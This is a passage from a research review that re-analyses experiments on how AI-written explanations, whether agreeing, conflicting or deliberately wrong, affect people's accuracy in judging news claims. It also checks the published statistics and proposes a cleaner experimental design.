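| COVID-19, confidence-weighted | 51.16 | 7.63 | Yes (p = .001) |
| Politics, detection accuracy | 55.56 | 40.97 | Not significantly (p = .199) |
| Politics, confidence-weighted | 48.71 | 42.28 | Not significantly (p = .137) |

Only one of the four results was significant, but its p-value of .001 makes chance an unlikely explanation. The order effect is still limited to how sure people were. For the same people and the same COVID-19 claims, the gap in plain accuracy went in the opposite direction and was somewhat larger when the content explanation came first.

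Most of the effect comes from the 38 people who read a content explanation first and then a social explanation that agreed. Their confidence-weighted score was half their plain accuracy. In the other three results for agreeing pairs, the weighted score was at most about 11 points below plain accuracy. Any account of the order effect therefore has to explain why weighting by confidence lowered these people's scores so much, even though they were usually right and had just read two explanations that agreed.

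Gong and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of explanation prompt different kinds of thinking. A social explanation gives readers a basis for a quick judgement, such as the fact that the speaker is a governor and ought to know the law. Such a judgement is easy to sway, so it matters a great deal whether the second explanation agrees. A content explanation draws attention to the claim's wording and logic, which encourages readers to analyse it. They then hold a firmer view, and the second explanation has less effect.

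The idea comes from research on persuasion. *Content Versus Source Cue Information as a Basis for Credibility Judgments* (Reinhard and Sporer, 2010) reports three experiments on how people decide whether to believe someone. When people had little stake in the task, only features of the speaker, such as attractiveness, affected their judgements. When they were more involved, what the speaker said also mattered. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994), people read strong, weak or ambiguous messages from a source with high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, they judged the message by its source's credibility alone.

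In these experiments, how much people cared about the task determined which information they used. Gong and colleagues instead propose that the information people see first determines how carefully they think. The older findings do not establish this, though it may be true. Chaiken and Maheswaran also found that when the task was important and the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility influenced even people who read carefully. Someone who starts with a social explanation may therefore analyse the claim closely but still be biased towards believing or doubting the speaker.

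The results only partly fit the account. If reading the content explanation first made people hard to sway, their verdicts should have depended little on whether the second explanation agreed. But when the content explanation came first, accuracy on COVID-19 claims was 42 points higher with agreeing pairs than with conflicting ones. Only the confidence-weighted scores were nearly the same for both. People who had analysed a claim and then read a second explanation supporting the first would presumably feel more confident, but the low weighted score suggests that many were unsure when they were right or very sure when they were wrong.

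The experiment also produced data that could have tested the account more directly. If the account is right, people who read the social explanation first should have changed their verdicts and confidence more between the first explanation and the second. But Gong and colleagues do not report the answers people gave after the first explanation. They did not measure how people were thinking either, and they suggest that future researchers use reaction times and eye-tracking to do so.

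Gong and colleagues also had to explain why the order effect did not appear for politics. Every claim came with the speaker's name, and they suggest that people reading a content explanation about a politician's claim were already thinking about party and reputation. Many participants did mention political bias when describing their decisions. But the COVID-19 claims also came with names, and both COVID-19 examples in the paper came from politicians. Gong and colleagues also did not test whether the order effect differed between the two topics. They found a significant effect for COVID-19 but not for politics, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison would be.

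If both groups judged the same claims, the results rule out the possibility that people always followed the explanation they had read last in a conflicting pair. If they had, reversing the order would have turned every right answer into a wrong one and vice versa, and accuracy in the two orders would add up to 100%. It adds up to about 67% for COVID-19 and 51% for politics. People sided with the wrong explanation more often than not in both orders, so something other than reading order was misleading them.

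### What Gong and colleagues conclude

Gong and colleagues conclude that AI explanations can help people detect misinformation in many cases, depending largely on whether the explanations agree. Agreeing explanations were the most effective in both experiments, across two topics and two groups of participants. Content and social explanations each helped on their own in the first experiment. Conflicting explanations did not make people more accurate than no explanation. The researchers therefore recommend that designers prioritize explanations that agree, but warn that forcing agreement could make an AI system seem more certain than it should be.

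Some participants in the second experiment described using the explanations to confirm what they already thought, but others wrote that they had compared the two arguments, noticed gaps or wanted more evidence. Gong and colleagues take these comments as a sign that conflicting explanations can encourage critical thinking without making people more accurate. They think this helps explain why people in the first experiment rated conflicting explanations as more useful than single ones.

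The researchers call their findings preliminary and plan further studies to confirm them. They tested explanations that one model wrote about two topics, and they expect that order may matter differently for subjects such as climate, finance or entertainment. They also note that real systems usually give a verdict along with the reasons. People who see a verdict might let it settle any conflict between the explanations, and so examine them less closely than these participants did.

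## What besides agreement could explain those results

In Gong and colleagues' study, people were more accurate when the explanations agreed. The agreeing explanations may have been correct more often than the others, and the claims that came with them may have been easier to judge. Either difference would raise accuracy even if agreement had no effect. Mishra and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier research on AI advice, where disagreement tended to come with worse advice.

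### Correct explanations

Suppose that a share p of the explanations is correct, and that people follow an explanation at the same rate, f, whether it is correct or wrong. They judge a claim correctly when they follow a correct explanation or reject a wrong one, so:

accuracy = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) also relate people's accuracy to how often they follow an AI and how often it is right. They point out that these two rates determine only a range of possible accuracy. If both rates are two-thirds, people could be right every time, by overruling only the AI's errors, or a third of the time, by overruling only its correct advice. The formula gives a single figure, about 56%, because it assumes that people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

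That assumption is a simplification, but a reasonable one for Gong and colleagues' participants, who got no feedback between claims, and for others in the same position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants without feedback relied equally on good and bad AI advisers, although they rated the advisers somewhat differently.

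If every agreeing pair was correct and people followed 85% of them, their accuracy would be 85%, as it was in the first experiment. The same follow rate would put the other groups in roughly the order observed. If half the claims had agreeing pairs, all correct, and half had conflicting pairs in which content and social explanations were correct equally often, a single explanation from this set would be correct about 75% of the time.

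| Explanations shown | Share correct (assumed) | Accuracy if people follow 85% | Accuracy in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pair | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| One explanation | 75% | 68% | 71% to 73% |
| Conflicting pair | 50% | 50% | 61% |

This calculation assumes that people follow explanations equally readily in every row, so agreement has no effect on their behaviour. The real groups did somewhat better than the last two predictions, perhaps because people also used what they already knew. Gong and colleagues do not state which claims the single-explanation groups judged, so the 75% is a guess.

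Agreement may still affect how readily people follow explanations. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car prices, the AI's advice was no more likely to be right when its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. But when participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the assessments were hidden. They also followed wrong advice more often (75.0% compared with 62.5%). Seeing that the assessments conflicted made almost no difference.

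In that experiment, visible agreement raised accuracy by nearly four percentage points because most of the advice was right. The same changes in behaviour would have left accuracy unchanged if about 58% of the advice had been right, and lowered it by three points if only 43.67% had been.

Other experiments suggest that agreement can mislead. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AI models that were each right 70% of the time. People relied too much on the models when most of them agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced this overreliance. In the quiz games in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams abandoned correct first guesses more often, over 10% of the time, when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

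### Whether the agreeing pairs were mostly correct

In the full collection, GPT-4o's verdicts were right for only 43.67% of the claims with agreeing explanations. If the agreeing pairs in the experiment had been correct that rarely, people who followed 85% of them would have been right about 46% of the time. The highest accuracy they could have reached would have been about 56%, by doing the opposite of what every explanation suggested.

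The agreeing pairs that participants saw were probably mostly correct. Participants could instead have done better than the formula predicts by telling correct pairs from wrong ones, but to reach 85%, they would have had to accept every correct pair and reject nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones. That is unlikely, because people without explanations judged only 58% of claims correctly.

Gong and colleagues don't report how many pairs of explanations were correct, but the scores suggest about seven in eight. The published figures imply that nobody who saw agreeing explanations judged all eight claims correctly. If all eight pairs had been correct and these 41 people had each followed them 85% of the time, about 11 people would have had perfect scores. One wrong pair that misled everyone would explain why nobody did, but one very hard claim could also explain it.

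The paper's appendix also suggests that at least one agreeing pair was wrong. Gong and colleagues write there that the accuracy of the first explanation in an agreeing pair made no meaningful difference to how people revised their verdicts. They could make this comparison only if some agreeing pairs had two inaccurate explanations.

So many correct pairs are puzzling, because most agreeing pairs in the collection they came from were wrong. A random draw of eight would include at least seven correct pairs only about 1.5% of the time. The researchers reviewed the selected explanations and may have replaced some, but they say the review was meant to check that the explanations reflected how detection systems use cues. They may also have swapped the figures for agreeing and conflicting claims, since the other figure, 87.22%, is almost exactly seven in eight. But the overall accuracy they report,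 67.45%, is closer to the 69% implied by the printed order than to the 62% implied by the swapped order.

### Easier claims

A claim gets two correct explanations when its wording and its speaker both correctly suggest whether it is true. People may judge such a claim correctly without help. For example, the false claim about athletes "dropping dead" sounds exaggerated, whereas the claim about city quarantines is true even though it sounds too absolute.

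In the first experiment, participants with explanations gave a verdict before reading them, so Gong and colleagues could have checked whether the agreeing group had easier claims. They do not report how accurate those first verdicts were. If both groups had started at 57.67%, the accuracy of people without explanations, the agreeing group would have had to change at least 27% of its verdicts to finish at 85.06%, while the conflicting group would have had to change at least 3% to reach its final accuracy.

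Gong and colleagues found, however, that people in every group were reluctant to change their verdicts, and that the groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so. The agreeing group therefore probably had more right answers from the start. This is not certain, because a difference that is not statistically significant can still be real.

The confidence results are better evidence that the agreeing explanations had an effect. When people kept their verdicts, their confidence rose more with agreeing explanations than with conflicting ones (p = .022) or content explanations alone (p = .040). But if the claims were easier, more people would have started with the right answer and then read two explanations supporting it. That support could have raised their confidence without making anyone more accurate.

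### Why people chose the wrong side of conflicting pairs

In the first experiment, people with conflicting explanations did about as well as people without explanations, so they may have kept their own answers. The second experiment's results are harder to explain, because accuracy with conflicting pairs was 22% to 35%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

In the political results, accuracy with agreeing pairs and accuracy with conflicting pairs add up to 99.5% when the content explanation came first and to exactly 100% when the social explanation did. For COVID-19, the totals are 105% and 104%.

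People may have followed the second explanation equally often whether it was right or wrong, and it may usually have been wrong in conflicting pairs. If they followed it 78% of the time and the explanations in agreeing pairs were always correct, they would judge 78% of agreeing pairs correctly. They would judge only 22% of conflicting pairs correctly if the second explanation was always wrong there. The COVID-19 results would fit if the second explanation was correct in about 11% of conflicting pairs.

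Gong and colleagues say they balanced the order and accuracy of the explanations, which counts against this hypothesis, although they are describing the first experiment. With that balance, people who followed the second explanation would be right half the time. The hypothesis also works only if the two groups saw different conflicting pairs, because the explanation that comes second in one order comes first in the other.

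People might instead have preferred one kind of explanation, which happened to be wrong in most of the conflicting pairs. That would lower accuracy in both orders. Gong and colleagues balanced the two kinds before drawing the final claims at random, but a draw that small could still be unbalanced. If each kind was equally likely to be correct, there would be about a 22% chance that one kind or the other was correct in at least five of six conflicting pairs. Even then, people would need a strong preference for the kind that was usually wrong to bring accuracy down to 22%.

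The explanations may also have had little effect. If the claims with agreeing pairs were easy and those with conflicting pairs were deceptive, people would do well on the first set and badly on the second even if they ignored the explanations. This would also explain why people with explanations seem to have done about as well overall as the control groups.

The first experiment makes this less likely. It used the same 12 COVID-19 claims, yet people shown conflicting explanations judged 61% of claims correctly, compared with 32% to 35% in the second experiment. The Mechanical Turk participants were less accurate in general, but their control group scored only ten points below the Prolific control group. Gong and colleagues could test the idea by reporting how often the control groups judged each claim correctly.

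### Checking the published statistics

The published averages, standard deviations and group sizes allow a rough check of the first experiment's tests. The t value in the table below is the difference between two groups' averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. The calculation treats each person as one observation. For groups of this size, a t value above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

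| Comparison in the first experiment | Difference | t | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: agreeing over conflicting | 24.5 points | 15.3 | < .001 |
| Accuracy: agreeing over content only | 12.0 points | 5.4 | < .001 |
| Accuracy: social only over none | 13.0 points | 3.2 | < .001 |
| Usefulness: conflicting over content only | 0.45 | 1.7 | < .001 |
| Usefulness: conflicting over social only | 0.29 | 1.1 | .027 |
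| Understanding: content only over conflicting | 0.33 | 1.3 | .021 |

The main differences in accuracy hold up, but the claim that people found conflicting explanations more useful than single ones does not. Gong and colleagues compared ranks instead of averages, which can change a result somewhat but would rarely turn a t of 1.7 (a p-value of about .10) into a p-value below .001. People may therefore have found conflicting explanations no more useful than single ones. If so, there is no need to explain why they preferred explanations that did not help them.

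The overall test of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the averages. Gong and colleagues report a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 180.10 for 213 people. If everyone with agreeing explanations had outscored everyone with a single explanation, and both groups had outscored everyone else, the statistic would be about 182 before correcting for tied scores. But the groups overlapped far more than that. People without explanations, for example, averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The published spreads imply a statistic of about 70, which is still far larger than chance would produce.

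One possible reason is that the tests did not count each person as one observation. Gong and colleagues do not clearly state what they counted. Treating every judgement as a separate observation would give only about 76, so it does not explain the 180. Another clue is their test of changes in confidence, which has an F statistic of 3.96 and a p-value of .014. With the 169 people in the four explanation groups as observations, the same F statistic would have a p-value of about .009. The reported p-value fits about 48 observations, which is what 12 claims in four groups would produce.

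The results also contain smaller discrepancies. The content group's average of 73.06% is impossible if 40 people each judged eight claims, since the nearest possible averages are 72.81% and 73.13%. In the second experiment, the spreads for COVID-19 accuracy imply an F statistic of at least 270 for the effect of agreement, but the published figure is 58.8. The analysis of political claims has the degrees of freedom for 72 people, although the two groups had 77. These may be reporting errors, and the large gaps in accuracy don't depend on them. But the exact p-values deserve little weight until other researchers can check the data.

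### The missing verdict and the small set of claims

Leaving out GPT-4o's verdict isolated the effect of the explanations, but it also makes conflicting explanations look less helpful than they might be in practice. GPT-4o's verdict was right for 87.22% of the claims with conflicting explanations in the full collection, so people who saw and followed such verdicts could have done much better than the 22% to 61% in the experiments.

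The missing verdict may also explain why conflict mattered so much to these participants but so little to the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study. Those buyers always saw the AI's overall advice, which they could still follow when its two assessments conflicted.

Gong and colleagues used only 12 claims per topic, which let them check each claim and explanation by hand. But the agreeing and conflicting pairs belonged to different claims, so a few unusual claims could create a gap between the two kinds of pair. Recruiting more people would not solve this, because they would all judge the same few claims.

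Mishra and colleagues' results show how much the choice of items can matter. Across their 64 car listings, accuracy varied greatly between listings but hardly at all between participants. At the participants' average accuracy, about 82% of answers would be right for a listing one standard deviation easier than average, and about 41% for a listing one standard deviation harder. Part of this variation arose because the AI was wrong about some listings. News claims may vary less or more than car listings, but 12 claims are too few to average out differences of that size.

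### An experiment that would separate agreement from correctness

Researchers could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of correctness by showing the same claims with every combination of correct and wrong explanations. For each claim, they would write a content explanation and a social explanation for both "true" and "false". They could then make four pairs, each with one content and one social explanation. Two pairs would agree, one with both explanations correct and one with both wrong. The other two would conflict, with only the content explanation correct in one and only the social explanation correct in the other.

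Each participant would see a claim only once, with one of its four pairs of explanations chosen at random. There would be 48 claims, half of them true, and each participant could judge 16, four with each type of pair. Every claim would appear equally often with each type, so easy claims could no longer bias the results in favour of agreement. A control group would judge the same claims without explanations, and other groups would see single explanations.

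Different accounts of Gong and colleagues' results lead to different predictions. The figures below assume that people judge 58% of the claims correctly without help.

| What people do | Both correct | Both wrong | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow explanations 85% of the time, right or wrong | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Ignore explanations | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Judge claims better when explanations agree | Above 58% | Above 58% | About 58% |

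When both explanations are correct, people could become more accurate either by judging claims better or by following the explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar point about accurate AI systems, whose users can perform well by "merely complying with the system". Telling better judgement from compliance therefore requires pairs in which both explanations are wrong. If agreement only makes people readier to follow explanations, it will lower accuracy on these pairs.

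The single-explanation groups would show whether agreement adds anything to the effect of one explanation. If the effect were as large as in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, where the rate of following correct advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, researchers would need about 340 judgements per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more to allow for differences between claims. The analysis should treat both people and claims as samples from larger populations, as Mishra and colleagues did with people and listings. Otherwise, a result that depends on a few claims could seem to apply to misinformation in general.

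Giving a first answer can affect the result, so researchers could ask only a random half of the participants for a verdict before showing the explanations. They could then use the control group to estimate how the other half would have answered. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first answer already matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether that person relied on it. Researchers could also show a random half of the participants an AI verdict, to test whether it settles conflicts between explanations.

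For this design, the researchers would have to ask a model for wrong explanations, as Danry and colleagues did, and these may be more or less convincing than the errors a model makes by itself. A separate group could rate each explanation's persuasiveness before the experiment, so that the researchers could match correct and wrong explanations that are similarly persuasive. The researchers could also include some wrong verdicts and explanations that a model produced without being asked to, and compare how often people follow these and the requested ones.

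## Experiments that compare correct and wrong explanations

Researchers can test how wrong explanations affect people's judgement by showing correct and wrong explanations of the same claims. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with 589 Americans and 28 news headlines. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study that included the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline.

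### What wrong verdicts and wrong explanations did to belief

Each participant judged 20 headlines. They rated each headline on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), read feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. The feedback was only a verdict for 289 people, while the other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong, and everyone received both correct and wrong feedback.

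Every headline had one correct and one wrong explanation, so easy headlines could not all be paired with the same kind of explanation, as they may have been in Gong and colleagues' experiments. For example, one true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The correct explanation was that he was in Poland in March, and the wrong one was that he had never visited troops there, only troops in Germany who might go to Poland. Neither explanation cited a source.

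The researchers had GPT-3 write five explanations for each side of each headline. They kept those that stayed closest to the headline and repeated the fewest words, then checked them by hand. Participants therefore saw some of GPT-3's better explanations, though current models write far more fluently.

The table shows the average final ratings implied by the paper's regression, a statistical model that estimates belief from whether the headline is true and the kind of feedback.

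| Feedback | Belief in false headlines (1–5) | Belief in true headlines (1–5) | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation to the wrong verdict moved both ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction. People who read wrong explanations believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

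In the text of their paper, Danry and colleagues give larger numbers for true headlines, writing that wrong verdicts decreased belief in them (β = −1.72) and that wrong explanations decreased it further (β = −0.72). But these coefficients are interaction terms, which measure how much an effect on true headlines differs from the same effect on false ones. The effect of a wrong verdict on belief in true headlines is 0.71 − 1.72, or −1.01, so reading −1.72 as the fall in belief overstates it by about 70%.

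The coefficient of 0.32 for wrong explanations of false headlines (p = .009) also needs careful interpretation, because it is the difference between two effects. An explanation raised belief in a false headline by 0.25 when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 0.07 when the verdict was correct.

Most of the harm therefore came from the wrong verdict and not from the reasons. The reasons still mattered, and they did more harm when wrong than good when correct. A correct explanation widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while a wrong one reduced it by 0.50. If the AI is right about a share q of headlines, explanations improve on bare verdicts only when:

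0.22q > 0.50(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 69%. The calculation assumes that people would respond to each explanation the same way regardless of the AI's overall accuracy. That is plausible if they never learn which verdicts were right, but people who notice several errors may start to trust the AI less.

The result may also depend on the kind of claim. In the 2024 version, Danry and colleagues report that another 610 people judged trivia, such as whether Monaco is the smallest country in the world. For trivia, wrong explanations had no significant effect beyond that of wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts without explanations were already very persuasive. After seeing them, people believed false trivia more than true trivia, with average ratings of 3.48 and 2.43. The researchers suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because little is at stake. People may also have had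 no opinion on many of the questions, and so accepted whatever answer the AI gave.

### Whether wrong explanations persuade more than correct ones

The title of the 2025 paper makes a stronger claim, that wrong explanations change people's beliefs more often than correct ones. The evidence is the average size of the change between a person's first and second ratings, in either direction, which measures how far ratings moved rather than how often. Wrong explanations moved ratings 0.29 points further than correct ones for false headlines (p = .003) and 0.40 points further for true headlines (p < .0001). The researchers note that they had not preregistered this comparison, or publicly committed to it before the experiment.

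A simple alternative is that wrong explanations could change people's judgements more because of where those judgements started. If someone already thinks a headline is probably false, an AI explanation that supports this view can't lower their belief in the headline much further, but one that contradicts it can raise that belief a lot.

Danry and colleagues do not tabulate the starting ratings, but their other figures pin them down closely. After correct explanations, belief in false headlines averaged 1.61, and ratings had moved by 0.39 on average, so the starting average can't have been above 2.00. After wrong explanations, belief averaged 2.64 and the average movement was 0.68, so it can't have been below 1.96. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. (It assumes that people who were about to get correct and wrong explanations started from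 the same average, which random assignment should roughly ensure.)

The next table divides each movement by the distance from the starting average to the end of the scale that the explanation favoured.

| Headlines | Explanation | Average movement | Room to move | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | 0.39 | 1.0 | 39% |
| False | Wrong | 0.68 | 3.0 | 23% |
| True | Correct | 0.54 | 1.75 | 31% |
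| True | Wrong | 0.94 | 2.25 | 42% |

For false headlines, correct explanations moved people a larger share of the possible distance than wrong explanations did. The larger effect of wrong explanations in the paper could therefore be due entirely to people having more room to move in that direction. For true headlines, wrong explanations still moved people a larger share of the distance, which suggests that it was easier to persuade people to doubt a true headline than to believe it.

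One reason may be that people tend to doubt news in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found this tendency in studies of news judgement, including those that showed headlines without pictures. An explanation that casts doubt on a headline would then match what people were already inclined to think. This fits both halves of the table, since the more effective explanation in each half supported "false".

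Dividing by the available room is only a rough correction, because an average doesn't show how many people started at the end of the scale. A better test would compare people who first answered wrongly and then read a correct explanation with people who first answered correctly and then read a wrong one. If both groups started out equally firm and the second group still moved further, wrong explanations would be more persuasive. Danry and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this test without a new experiment.

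The paper also attributes the difference to novelty and emotion, which help false news spread on social media. The experiment measured neither, and the pattern in the table gives little reason to use them to explain the results for false headlines.

### Reasons that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues also asked whether people notice bad logic. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and invalid if it could be true while the verdict is false. The claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is valid in this sense, even though it is false. One false headline was that Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The wrong explanation, that he had received honours for his research on HIV, is invalid because a scientist can receive such honours without winning a Nobel Prize.

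For false headlines, wrong explanations were less effective when they were invalid (β = −0.35, p = .02). The regression implies averages of 2.35 for invalid explanations and 2.58 for valid ones. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.46 and 2.48). Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot faulty arguments could protect them from misleading AI.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because each headline had only one wrong explanation, so comparing valid and invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. The materials for the 2024 version list 11 false headlines, four with valid wrong explanations and seven with invalid ones. The seven include "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and a story that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce after her husband came out as gay. The four include a report that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and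 delete it. Participants may have rejected the seven headlines with invalid explanations because the headlines were absurd, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

The published analysis may include people who never saw an explanation. Danry and colleagues write that they used only the 6,000 ratings made with explanations. But the table of results gives 11,780 observations, the number for all 589 participants, including the 289 who saw only verdicts. If the table is right, some of the apparent effect of logic must come from the headlines themselves.

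The paper's conclusion that invalid explanations of false headlines had no effect is also too strong. Average belief in those headlines was 2.35 after wrong feedback, well above the 1.78 after correct feedback with an invalid explanation.

An exploratory analysis in the 2024 version offers some support for the idea that apparent logic matters. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to think that each premise supported the verdict. When wrong explanations scored higher, people believed false headlines more and true headlines less. How likely the premises were to seem true had no significant effect. Readers may therefore respond more to whether a reason seems to support the verdict than to whether it seems true, although this analysis is also weakened by its small number of headlines.

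Across the experiment, people's final ratings were about as accurate when the reasons for a correct verdict were invalid as when they were valid. The difference was 0.12 points for false headlines, which was not significant, and 0.02 for true ones. For the Fauci headline, for example, GPT-3's correct verdict came with the statement that Barack Obama had received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009, which has no bearing on whether Fauci won it in another year.

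An accuracy score counts these cases as successes because people reached the right answer. But someone who learns to accept such reasoning may be worse at judging the next claim without help. To detect this, researchers would have to test people afterwards on new headlines without AI feedback, which Danry and colleagues did not do.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Participants took a three-question cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles with a tempting but wrong answer. Their scores had no significant effect on how much wrong verdicts or wrong explanations influenced them. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may stop relying on their own reflection when an AI checks facts for them. However, a three-question test is a coarse measure, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect of careful thinking.

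People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by its verdicts. For each additional standard deviation of trust, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.35 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.23. Explanations did not significantly change this pattern. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have rated the AI as trustworthy because they had agreed with it.

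Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline might be more susceptible to wrong explanations of false headlines (β = 0.18, p = .02). This result is easy to misread because the coefficient is again an interaction term. The table below adds up the relevant coefficients to show how belief in false headlines changed with each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge.

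| Feedback on a false headline | Change in belief per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | −0.11 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | −0.18 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.16 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | −0.05 |

People who felt knowledgeable believed false headlines less than others did after three kinds of feedback, and about as much as others after a wrong explanation. A wrong explanation seems to have removed most of the advantage associated with feeling knowledgeable. The researchers did not test people's actual knowledge, which may differ from their self-ratings.

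### Explanations in a tool for checking news

Danry and colleagues did not ask people whether the explanations were useful. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) measured both usefulness and accuracy, with 406 online workers and 27 journalists. Participants judged eight news items on a dashboard, before and after seeing an AI's rating of how truthful each item was.

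The researchers simulated the AI by setting its eight ratings by hand. They deliberately made two wrong, rating a true item as fake and a fake one as true. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the dashboard. The first showed only the rating. The second added a readability score and highlighted emotional language and passages relevant to the item's truthfulness. The third added an explanation that people had written using material from fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

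The online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the AI's output, but the journalists' accuracy hardly changed (88% to 89%). The AI was right 75% of the time, so workers who always followed it would have scored 75%. To average 82% across the eight items, they must have correctly judged at least 28% of the ones the AI mislabelled.

This gain combines all three versions, so it shows the benefit of the whole tool and not of the explanations. Some of it could also come from answering twice. To isolate the effect of explanations, the researchers would need to compare workers who saw them with workers who saw only a rating. The accuracy tests instead compare workers with journalists within each version. Workers were significantly less accurate than journalists with highlights (p = .02), but not with the rating alone (p = .06) or with written explanations (p = .32).

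Schmitt and colleagues take the last result as a sign that written explanations brought lay people close to expert level. But each version had only eight to ten journalists, so even a fairly large gap might not have reached significance. The result with the rating alone was also not significant, so the same reasoning would imply that a rating without an explanation brings lay people close to expert level, which is implausible.

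*Beyond Transparency*, by Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), reports the same experiment, with the same recruitment figures and many identical test results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The later paper concludes more cautiously that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance". Accuracy was typically highest with written explanations but also varied most from person to person, so some people may have benefited while others did not.

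The effect on perceived usefulness was clearer, though small. Online workers who saw highlights or written explanations gave significantly higher usefulness scores (6.1 and 6.3 out of 7) than those who saw only the rating (about 5.9, inferred from the overall average). One of the two questions asked whether "the explainability features presented" were useful, even though the rating-only version had none, so people may have been scoring the dashboard in general.

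The explanations also raised trust in the simulated AI, although it was right about the same six items in every version. When Schmitt and colleagues asked what else would help, 20.3% of participants who had seen only a rating wanted to know how the AI had reached it, compared with 10.0% of those who had highlights and 8.3% of those who had written explanations. About 69% of participants mentioned the source's reputation when asked how they usually judge whether an article is reliable.

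Both workers and journalists became less accurate on the two mislabelled items after seeing the AI's output. They followed it less on these items than on the others, so they did not accept everything it produced. But the researchers had chosen clearly true and clearly fake items to mislabel, which should have made the errors easier to catch. People may follow an AI more readily when it is wrong about something less obvious.

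Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that written explanations led to blind trust, especially among online workers. However, their published comparisons of mislabelled items combine the three versions of the dashboard, so they cannot show that the explanations caused this trust. It is also unclear what reasons people read next to the two wrong ratings, since material from a fact-checking site would normally support the right verdict. Danry and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because they controlled which verdict each explanation supported.

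Journalists with high media literacy resisted the wrong ratings better than those with low literacy, but the 27 journalists were split into three literacy levels, so each group was very small. The researchers found no such protection among online workers. They measured literacy by whether participants agreed with statements such as "I can identify misinformation in news". This resembles the self-rated knowledge that Danry and colleagues measured, which also did little to protect people from wrong explanations.

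### Earlier experiments and current models

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by a popular language model. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

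The 90% figure alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that called almost every headline false would also catch most of the false ones. People believed true headlines less when the AI mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Readers may have taken the AI's uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. The fact-checks did help in one way, by making people more willing to share true headlines that the AI had labelled correctly.

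In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim (2023) reports an experiment with 180 participants on adding explanations to an automated fact-checker. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the AI's verdict or intended to share the news. They did make people's judgements more alike, which is an improvement only if those judgements are correct. Lim takes this similarity as a sign that people were relying on the explanations.

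Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people follow AI output when it is wrong, but their results differ on how much the AI's reasons add to this effect. Highlighted words made little difference in Yao's study, whereas written arguments made people more willing to accept wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Highlighted words may be less persuasive than an argument, which would also fit Danry and colleagues' results, but Yao's and Palod's studies also differed in subject matter.

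Better models give correct explanations more often, so their explanations are more likely to help on average. But their mistakes may be more convincing, as Zhu and colleagues' tests with AI raters suggest. If a current model's wrong explanations did twice as much damage as GPT-3's and its correct ones helped no more, it would have to judge 82% of headlines correctly, instead of 69%, before its explanations improved on a verdict alone.

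## Experiments that show arguments on both sides

Danry and colleagues never showed participants the correct and the wrong explanation of a headline together. People who look up a claim online may well see both, for example when a chatbot's answer supports the claim and a fact-checking site rates it false. The experiment in *Beyond Detection* put people in this position.

### A wrong AI explanation next to a correct fact-check

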